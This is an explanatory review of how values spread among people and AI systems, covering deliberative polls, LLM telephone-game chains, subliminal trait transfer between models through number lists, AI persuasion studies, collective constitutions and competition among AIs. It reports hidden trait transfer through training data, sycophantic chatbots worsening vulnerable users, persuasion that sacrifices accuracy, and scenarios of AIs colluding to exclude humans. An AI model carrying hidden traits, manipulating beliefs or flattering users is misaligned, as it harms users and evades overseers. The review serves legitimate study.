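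When it came to voting, however, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points a year after the event, compared with 4 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, since participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress. Part of the gap may have existed before the event, because participants were already somewhat more liberal and better educated than the comparison group. A statistical model that accounted for many such differences still underestimated support for Biden among participants with middling views.

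A copying account would predict the quick return to old opinions, because people went home to the same friends and the same news, but forgetting would produce it too. Either way, a weekend of discussion is unlikely to change which values a population holds in the long run. Fishkin and his colleagues say this doesn't matter for consultation, whose purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh.

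It is harder to say whether deliberation filters out values that are merely catchy. The design removes some of the advantages a catchy value might have, because both sides get equal attention and participants answer in private, which gives them less reason to go along with the crowd. Information alone isn't enough, since people in earlier events who only read the materials changed their minds little or not at all. But Kunnas calls a deliberative assembly a slower and more thoughtful contest between replicators, and the polls don't rule that out. A person who spends three days with the same dozen people has plenty of chances to copy them, and may pick up an argument that is catchy but not good.

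The most relevant evidence comes from two case studies in *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (Niemeyer, 2011). Niemeyer concluded that deliberation corrected distortions in public opinion caused by manipulation or by too much attention to issues with symbolic power. An issue that dominates debate because of its symbolism is close to what people mean by a catchy issue. However, two cases are too few to show that deliberation usually corrects such distortions.

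*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) reports that reasoning improved in the vast majority of the 19 forums it examined. Its index measures, roughly, whether people who agree about the underlying considerations also agree about what to do. A group could score well on this kind of consistency while applying a value that its members had picked up without thinking. Activities that built a sense of the group made the most difference to reasoning. The paper also reports that on complex issues, planning for a forum to affect policy directly may make people reason worse.

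A more direct test would measure catchiness separately. Researchers could show one group messages about several values and record how readily each value spread, then have a second group deliberate about the same values. If deliberation filters out values that are merely catchy, support should fall most for those that spread easily in the first group but that the second group struggles to defend.

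Even if deliberation passed that test, it would have to reach many more people to affect elections. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether automated discussions could help it do so. The alternative is to let a small deliberating group decide for everyone. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that this would violate self-government, because other citizens would have to obey conclusions they had no part in reaching.

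## How AI systems pass on and alter values

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI enters culture by generating ideas, transmitting them and selecting which ones reach people. For example, a mother whose son keeps answering back can ask a chatbot what to do, and its advice may favour obedience or independence. If she has it summarize a parenting book for her sister, it passes on the book's values and may alter them. When she opens social media, another program picks which posts about parenting she sees.

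Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers then usually fine-tune them, which means training them further on examples or ratings of good answers. A model's training makes some answers more likely than others before the model passes anything on. A value that is common in what models write may therefore spread easily, or training may just have made it likely from the start.

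### Texts that models keep rewriting

In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran the telephone game with a language model in place of people. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) report in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that the model's retellings favoured much the same content as people's do, including gender stereotypes, threats and bad news. They then ran much longer chains of their own, each starting from a human-written text such as a scientific abstract. A model rephrased the text, wrote a new one inspired by it or continued it, and a fresh copy of the same model did the same to the result, for 50 steps. They ran 1,800 chains, covering six models, three tasks and 20 texts, with five repeats of each combination. Software scored every text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

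Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero, regardless of the initial text. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

To measure how strongly a chain pulled texts toward one form, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores:

final score = A + B × initial score

If B is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the attractor, A/(1 − B). The attractor's strength is defined as 1 − B. For example, positivity runs from −1 to 1, and if A is 0.4 and B is 0.2, its attractor is at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.3 after 50 steps and 0.46 after 100, while a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.58 and then to about 0.52.

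Models pulled texts toward their own tendencies most strongly when continuing a text, which gave them more freedom, and least strongly when rephrasing it. After fine-tuning, two models pulled toxicity down more strongly than before and settled on shorter, more difficult texts. Looking at a single step could be misleading. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were at first less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3 model, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

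B is also zero when the final scores are unrelated to the initial ones, even if the final scores are scattered across the scale, which is a weakness of the measure. This isn't a concern for toxicity, where the scores did cluster near zero, but it is more of one for positivity in the two Llama models, whose texts ended up in two separate groups.

The chains are good evidence of attraction, since texts with very different starting points changed in the same direction without one version having to outcompete another. But the change was in tone, and a model could turn an angry demand for obedience into a polite one without changing the value it expresses. A test of values would start some chains with texts favouring obedience and others with texts favouring independence, then check what each text recommended 50 steps later. It would also need newer models, which may drift in a different direction.

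### Conventions among models

In a chain, each model sees only the previous text. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, let models influence one another. They ran groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. In each round, two agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's instructions listed its last five encounters but didn't mention a wider group.

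One letter still took over the whole group, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested. Every letter would have worked equally well, yet some won much more often than others. This was partly because some models favoured certain letters from the outset, but that can't be the full explanation.

When the only options were the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is no different from chance. By the third encounter, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The bias toward M came from how the model handled mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry grew as agents kept meeting others that already used M.

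M therefore had something like a copying advantage that came from neither fit nor an initial preference. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a variant winning because it spread more easily. But the letter that spread more easily varied from model to model.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter. In the comparable experiment with people, about 25% of the group had to push for a new name before it took over. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 groups that started by agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents.

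The set-up rewards only agreement, so it models choosing which side of the road to drive on better than it models moral disagreement. A parent who values independence isn't penalised when a neighbour values obedience. Each group also contained copies of a single model, so a group of different models might behave quite differently.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Models can also influence each other through training, because developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another this way even when the text has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

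1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" on what remains. The student is a copy of the same original model, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before. One explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. To match those numbers, the student has to shift the same way, which also makes it name cats more often. Consistent with this explanation, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer mostly disappears when researchers mask the few places where teachers with different traits would have written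 different things.

If this is right, the trait should pass only between models that work alike internally. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed in either direction between two unrelated models, Qwen and OLMo, and concluded that none did. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training data covered a broad range of topics.

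The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common shortcut known as LoRA, and not when they adjusted the whole model. It also depended on context. Qwen originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with Qwen's standard background instructions on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers when the test used the same instructions, but in only 12.9% when the test left them out. When the instructions in both training and testing said the model was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there.

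Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, asked what happens over many generations. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy on its numbers, trained another on that copy's numbers, and so on for ten generations. They then asked every generation to choose an animal:

| Model | Answers that mention owls |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0% |
| Owl-loving teacher | 100% |
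| First generation | 55.6% |
| Tenth generation | 21.1% |

After the large initial drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. When the researchers removed the background instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although measurements of its internal state still showed traces of the preference.

These figures are averages over three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because the teachers produced plenty of usable data. All eight teachers they tested mentioned owls every time, but the share of usable answers ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate chain, the teacher mostly answered in words instead of numbers, so almost nothing passed the filter and the preference disappeared. An equally strong preference could therefore be easy or almost impossible to pass on, for reasons unrelated to its content.

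The owl preference faded because each fresh copy of Qwen began without it and learned it imperfectly. A trait the original model already had would not face that loss. The owl preference also had no rival, so this isn't a case of a better-copied trait driving out a worse one.

A fondness for owls is a taste rather than a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that experiments like these can't even show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only a tendency to bring up the subject. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training often also makes related answers more likely, so what the student acquires is less specific than a single trait. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex traits can pass through unrelated data, so something closer to a value might too.

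### AI that persuades people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far language models can change people's opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 models, which argued for a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average.

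A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, a much larger share than for the Texas governor's television advertisements. However, the researchers measured opinions on policies, which can change while a person's values stay the same.

Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen and swap stories as doorstep canvassers do, moved opinions less than those given the plain instruction. This is almost the reverse of the doorstep experiments, where arguments without stories had no detectable effect. The doorstep conversations were about attitudes towards groups of people, which may respond less to facts than opinions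 on policy do.

Hackenburg and colleagues also selected replies directly for persuasiveness. They trained a model to predict which replies change minds, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but less than one point on average for commercial ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This doesn't show that selecting for persuasive values would produce bad ones, because accuracy is a standard for factual claims rather than values.

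*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy stances, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

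AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly by saying more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the debaters, who had since had extra coaching. The advantage of saying more should be largest on questions with many facts to cite. It should be smaller with someone who thinks obedience matters for its own sake, because facts bear less on that belief.

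Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so these results don't show how long the change lasted. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Giving money is a more demanding test than moving a rating slider, but a person can make one donation without coming to value generosity more.

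In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the models which side to argue for, so the advantage belonged to the persuader rather than to any particular opinion. In the earlier example, one value gains converts at a rate of 0.84 a year and its rival at 0.80. If AI raises both rates by half, the first value's advantage grows from 0.04 to 0.06, and it wins sooner. If only the weaker side has AI, that side wins if AI raises its rate by more than 5%. Access to AI could therefore decide a close contest, regardless of which value spread more easily before.

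### When many people ask the same model

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't tell it which side to take, so the answer depends more on the chatbot's training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) compares 106 language models' answers to questions about 625 situations with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using Schwartz's ten types of value. The models clustered at the edge of the human range. Most differed more from the most similar country than any two countries differed from each other. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training that aims to make models stable and easy to control.

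They also found that the answers of many models varied less than those of the people in any one country. This is less surprising, because a single model answering repeatedly is more like one person than a nation. The similarity between models from different companies is more informative, but it could have arisen because the companies train for the same qualities or because their models learned from one another's text. Models that share a source aren't independent cases, just as countries that share a religion aren't.

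On the whole, the experiments on models are better explained by drift toward what training has made likely than by competition in which the most transmissible value wins. The rewritten texts lost their toxicity with no rival value present, and the owl preference faded as answers moved back towards those of the original model. The game with letters did have a winner that spread more easily, but different models produced different winners. The evidence for transmissibility would be stronger if the same value kept winning in groups built from many unrelated models, whichever value those models had favoured on their own.

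A model's habits could still affect which values people hold. Suppose that each year a share g of people take their view from a chatbot, which recommends independence with probability m. Everyone else follows the basic equation, so the share p who hold independence changes by roughly

dp/dt = s·p(1 − p) + g(m − p)

Without the chatbot, a copying advantage (s) of 0.04, the Middletown rate, would eventually spread independence to everyone. If people also adopt the chatbot's recommendations at a rate (g) of 0.04, and it recommends independence only 30% of the time, the share of people who value independence settles at about 55% (the square root of 0.3). If neither value has a copying advantage, that share ends up matching the chatbot's 30%, however small g is. A chatbot with fixed habits has the same effect as a committed minority on each side, because it influences people who can't influence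 it.

Programs that choose what people see could have similar effects without recommending anything. In the earlier model of limited attention, 10% more notice was enough for the weaker value to win. *The dynamics of cultural systems* describes language models and recommendation algorithms as products of culture that now filter and recombine it automatically. Han and colleagues add that recommendations shape what users want next, and that what users do becomes training data for the algorithm.

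The chatbot's answers will change if developers keep retraining it on what people write. If m always equalled p, the second term in the equation would vanish and the chatbot would have no effect on the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) distinguishes between AI as a mirror of culture and AI as an engine of it, and argues that the same systems are both. How much a chatbot acts as an engine depends partly on its developers. The more they train it to give particular answers regardless of what its users think, the more it will pull users toward those answers.

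## Choosing the values of AI systems

Developers can choose a chatbot's values by asking the public what it wants, asking people which of two values is wiser, or keeping the models that do best in tests and attract the most users. Each method favours a different kind of value.

### Asking the public

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a constitution, which is a list of principles in ordinary language, and fine-tune a model to follow it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked the public to supply the principles.

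The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including one that AI should put the needs of marginalized communities first and another that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

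They didn't simply pick the statements with the most support. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement supported by 97% of A and 70% of B has 88% support overall but scores only 0.68. A statement supported by 86% of each group is slightly less popular but scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

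*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule. The cut-off requires much more than a majority, but it protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough for the software to put them in a separate group. If 10% of each group object to a statement and the rest agree, it still scores 0.81.

The score also depends on how many people already agree with a statement, so a value can qualify because it spreads easily, as long as it has spread in both groups. A value that is still spreading is at a disadvantage. If support is equal in both groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach the cut-off. At the Middletown rate of 0.04 a year, a value takes about 43 years to go from 50% to 85%.

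Huang and her colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one Anthropic was using for Claude. The public model showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. The results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but not that the model acquired the public's values.

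OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English. They reviewed questions on which people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the model's earlier training had included data on human preferences.

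OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The participants never saw the final proposals, and OpenAI did not report whether a model trained on the new version behaved differently. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is still investing in this kind of feedback.

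OpenAI's staff had the final say, so a value could not get into the Spec through popularity alone. But this means the result depends on which values prevail among the staff. Neither project gave people the time and balanced information that participants in a deliberative poll receive, so both mostly recorded the opinions people already had.

### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes a different kind of record, called a moral graph. Each entry has a situation, two values, and a link pointing to the value that people consider wiser in that situation. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, tried the method with about 500 people chosen to represent the US population. One topic was how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion.

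A minority value can win without converting anyone if people are asked which value is wiser instead of which they favour. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot what to do about a son who answers back, and that 70 of 100 participants favour strictness while 30 favour patience. Strictness would win a vote. But if all 30 supporters of patience call it wiser, and 25 of the others admit that it is wiser than what they do themselves, patience wins by 55 to 45.

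The method guards against only one kind of popularity, because people can also copy their opinions about what is wise. They may call patience wiser because they have often heard others praise it, so a value that merely sounds wise would have an advantage. The links could also form a circle, leaving no value as the wisest.

In the trial, Republicans and Democrats came to agree on which values the chatbot should use when someone asks about abortion, although they still disagreed about abortion itself. This is better evidence than a simple majority because the two sides were not just voting for their party's position. But both groups share a national culture, and they may have agreed on little beyond how to treat a worried woman. A harder test would present the same pairs of values to people in Australia and Pakistan, where opinions about obedience have moved in opposite directions.

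### Whether the origins of human values matter

Votes, surveys and moral graphs start from what people value now. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider whether the origins of those values give people a reason to change them. They apply the debunking argument described earlier to natural selection, which favoured values that helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values were right. They accept that such arguments are extremely controversial, but point out that even an unsound one could change how people vote or how an AI behaves.

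The origins of values could also affect whose preferences should count, so developers can't avoid the problem by leaving everything to a vote. Suppose people want to ignore the preferences of conscious AI systems only because their ancestors had humans to cooperate with and no machines. Dale and Saad think this might undermine the case for excluding those systems. They also suggest that a procedure might have to disregard people whose preferences come from discredited beliefs about outsiders.

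That second suggestion would be dangerous in practice. Every value has a history, so someone would have to decide which histories disqualify people from voting. Officials could use this power against anyone they disagreed with. It would be safer to let everyone vote and treat a value's origins as a reason to look for other evidence in its favour.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, takes a more favorable view of the values that natural selection produced. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids the poison before it can do harm, and organisms whose tastes regularly misled them died out. Over time, this gave people an intricate set of values, most of which they could not write down. If so, any written constitution will leave a lot out. But this history is only evidence that people's values helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Heylighen himself says that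 natural selection promotes selfishness and a desire for dominance.

Dale and Saad also worry that an AI could encounter a debunking argument after its release and abandon the values its developers gave it. They would rather it changed its values too little than too much, because people can later correct too small a change but may not survive a disastrous one. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test this, they suggest using three versions of GPT-4 with different moral theories. Researchers would show the models made-up evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then have them vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget.

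This protection depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose a bad argument fools each of the three 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools all three 0.1% of the time. If they are so alike that whatever fools one fools the others, it fools all three 10% of the time. The earlier comparison of 106 language models found that most of them gave similar answers to questions about values, so a real parliament might be closer to the second case. Requiring unanimity would also block some good arguments. If each member independently accepted a good argument 90% of the time, all three would accept it 73% of the time.

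### Selection by tests and users

Developers also choose values without asking anyone about them, whenever they build on the models that score well in tests and drop the rest. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explores where this could lead. His study is a computer simulation of abstract beliefs, not an experiment on real AI systems. Each belief is just two numbers, one for how good it looks in a test and one for how much good or harm it does in the world. The simulation works as follows:

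1. Each model receives a random set of beliefs.
2. The models take a test in which each question draws on some of their beliefs. A model's score is the average of how good those beliefs look.
3. Models with higher scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.
4. The process repeats over many generations.

In effect, a belief is transmissible if it looks good in tests. Its fit depends on the good or harm it does in the world, which has no direct effect on whether it gets copied.

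Eicher starts with bell-shaped distributions for both numbers, each centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. The share of beliefs that look good but do harm is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

If ρ is 0, how good a belief looks is unrelated to whether it is harmful, and a quarter of all beliefs look good but are harmful. If ρ is 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6, so the share is 1/4 − 1/12, or one sixth. The share falls to about 10% when ρ is 0.8 and to zero when ρ is 1.

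Half of all beliefs look good, and one sixth look good but are harmful, so a third of the good-looking beliefs are harmful. A test that removes bad-looking beliefs can therefore increase the share of remaining beliefs that look good but are harmful. When ρ was 0, this share rose from 25% at the start to about 35% at the end. Higher values of ρ led to models that did more good on average, so selecting on test scores helps when the tests are informative.

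In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters. One was mostly beneficial and looked good, one was nearly neutral and looked slightly good, and one was mostly harmful but looked as good as the beneficial one. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, harmful beliefs that looked good made up 32% at the end. When it supplied half, they made up 55%. These final shares aren't directly comparable to the starting ones, because they also include harmful beliefs that looked good from the other two clusters.

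Eicher then tried several remedies. When he only changed the test to target common harmful beliefs, the models did less good on average. Making a belief's appearance a better guide to its real value reduced the share of beliefs that looked good but were harmful by about four percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. When he combined both changes with random mutations in the models' beliefs, that share fell by about nine points, the models did more good, and their scores hardly changed.

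Nobody knows what ρ is for the tests that developers use, so the simulation can't show how many harmful values pass them. It also leaves out the possibility that a chatbot might lose users by giving them terrible advice, which could limit the harm. Eicher suggests adding a penalty for very harmful beliefs in future work.

Heylighen thinks selection by users will make AI submissive. In his view, animals became selfish because they had to compete to survive, but AI systems spread by being useful to people. He worries instead about sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users whatever pleases them. He reports that some people with paranoid or suicidal thoughts got worse after a chatbot encouraged them.

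If users choose a chatbot because it agrees with them, it will fit what they want at the time, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. A father who believes in strict obedience may prefer a chatbot that says he is right, even if he would later have been grateful for a challenge. Heylighen's confidence that selection for usefulness won't produce a desire for power is harder to accept. Users can judge only what they see, as in Eicher's tests, and an AI that is good at acquiring money or influence could be very useful to them.

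### Whether good values survive competition

Developers may have less control in the long run if many AI systems compete for resources. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that competition could eliminate much of what people care about, such as pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, because these use resources that a rival could spend on winning. The problem would remain even if developers could give an AI exactly the values they wanted.

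Some harmful competition leaves everyone worse off. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to make a deal. Carlsmith is more worried about values that give their holders an advantage. A common reassurance is that good agents can copy the strategies of ruthless ones. An AI that wants people to be happy can gather resources just as efficiently as one that wants paperclips, then use them to make people happy.

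Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A civilization with these values might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, would hold back and might lose the race. Agents with good values could also fall behind because they refuse to lie, because they take time to reflect, or because their values are less transmissible, meaning that it is harder to persuade others to adopt them.

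One commenter on the talk replied that defence has about an 80% chance of beating attack in space, in which case locusts couldn't easily seize what others already held. Carlsmith had expressed surprise in the talk at how confident people are about this.

At a workshop in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition can favour cooperative values. In his account, kindness, friendship and a sense of justice exist because groups that cooperate are stronger than individuals who fight one another. He thinks AIs could develop similar values if several conditions hold:

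- Many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain by working together.
- Cheating is possible, so they need values that discourage it.
- They remember one another and expect to meet again.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They can't work out the best move in every situation, so they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

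A simple game shows why repeated meetings and equal power matter. Two agents get 3 points each in any round when both cooperate and 1 each when both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose neither cooperates again once one has cheated, and each round is followed by another with probability w. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 3/(1 − w) points, while cheating from the start earns an average of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating earns more when w is above 1/2, which means the game lasts more than two rounds on average.

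Now suppose one agent is so powerful that it can take 3 points a round from an unwilling partner. If it cheats, it gets 5 points in the first round and 3 in every later round, which is always better than 3 throughout, so the partner can no longer punish it by refusing to cooperate.

Millidge gives several reasons why AIs might not meet his conditions. One could become much more powerful than the rest, or several could merge. AIs that could read one another's internal states might be unable to cheat, and so might not need many of the values that guard against cheating. AIs with enough computing power could calculate each time whether to cooperate. They might then cooperate a great deal without having anything people would recognize as moral values.

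People who commented on Millidge's talk also raised the problem that AIs could cooperate with one another and exclude humans. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Another distinguished between caring about a friend for her own sake and being friendly only while it is useful. In what appears to be his reply, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation needn't involve humans.

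Carlsmith and Millidge therefore disagree less than they seem to. Locust-like agents want the same resources as everyone else and have little to gain from sharing them, so they don't meet Millidge's second condition. Millidge's main evidence is that human cooperation evolved, mostly among people of similar power. Humans' treatment of less powerful animals is a less encouraging precedent for people who may one day live alongside much more powerful AIs. Carlsmith's evidence is even weaker, since locust-like civilizations exist only in a thought experiment. But if Carlsmith is even partly right, values that no human would endorse could prevail because they help an AI compete.

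Millidge suggests building as many well-meaning AIs as possible, with overlapping values, so that they would unite against a dangerous one. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents. He finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to enforce the ban could become a tyranny or stop people from learning and experimenting.

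### Values that spread too well or settle too early

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a memo from January 2024, considers what could go wrong even with a superintelligent AI that does what people want. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) People might use such an AI to explore new values, some of which could be "traps", the memo's term for value systems that are both viral and bad. A value system is viral if merely considering it gives a person a more than 50% chance of adopting it permanently, and bad if it is at most 1% as good as the values the person would reach through perfect reflection.

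Few existing values could be this contagious, because adults rarely change their values permanently. The memo's author expects advanced AI to find ideas that spread far more easily, perhaps by testing them on simulated people. AI can already out-argue expert debaters on policy questions, but shifting someone's opinion for a few minutes is very different from permanently changing their values.

People could avoid traps by refusing to consider new values, but then they would also miss better ones. Suppose that 1% of new value systems are good, another 1% are traps, and each trap captures half of the people who consider it. Someone who considers 100 value systems has a 63% chance of finding a good one and a 39% chance of falling into a trap. If they consider 500, the chances rise to 99% and 92%.

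The memo suggests several ways to improve these odds. Before any real person heard an argument, an AI could simulate someone hearing it and check whether they were persuaded by sound reasoning or by some flaw in the brain. Another is to use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for proving that something is true without revealing why. Alice could use one to show Bob that her value system has a property they both want, without exposing him to the values themselves.

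Both ideas have problems. Whoever built the first system would have to decide which reasons count as sound, and could easily mistake an unfamiliar moral reform for a trap. The second works only for properties that people can define precisely. Alice and Bob might both want a value that makes families happier, but they would struggle to define happiness well enough for a computer to prove that a value increases it.

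Developers could also entrench today's common values without meaning to. Suppose developers had trained a chatbot in Middletown in 1924 to recommend independence or strict obedience in the same proportions as the mothers who chose one or the other. It would have recommended independence 36% of the time. At the rates used in the earlier example of a chatbot's influence, the share valuing independence would have levelled off at 60%, whereas in the surveys it reached 82% by 1978.

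Developers can reduce this risk by asking the public again every few years and retraining the chatbot. But if the chatbot has already influenced the people they ask, the developers will partly be measuring its influence. To find out how much, they would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, which will become harder as fewer such people remain.
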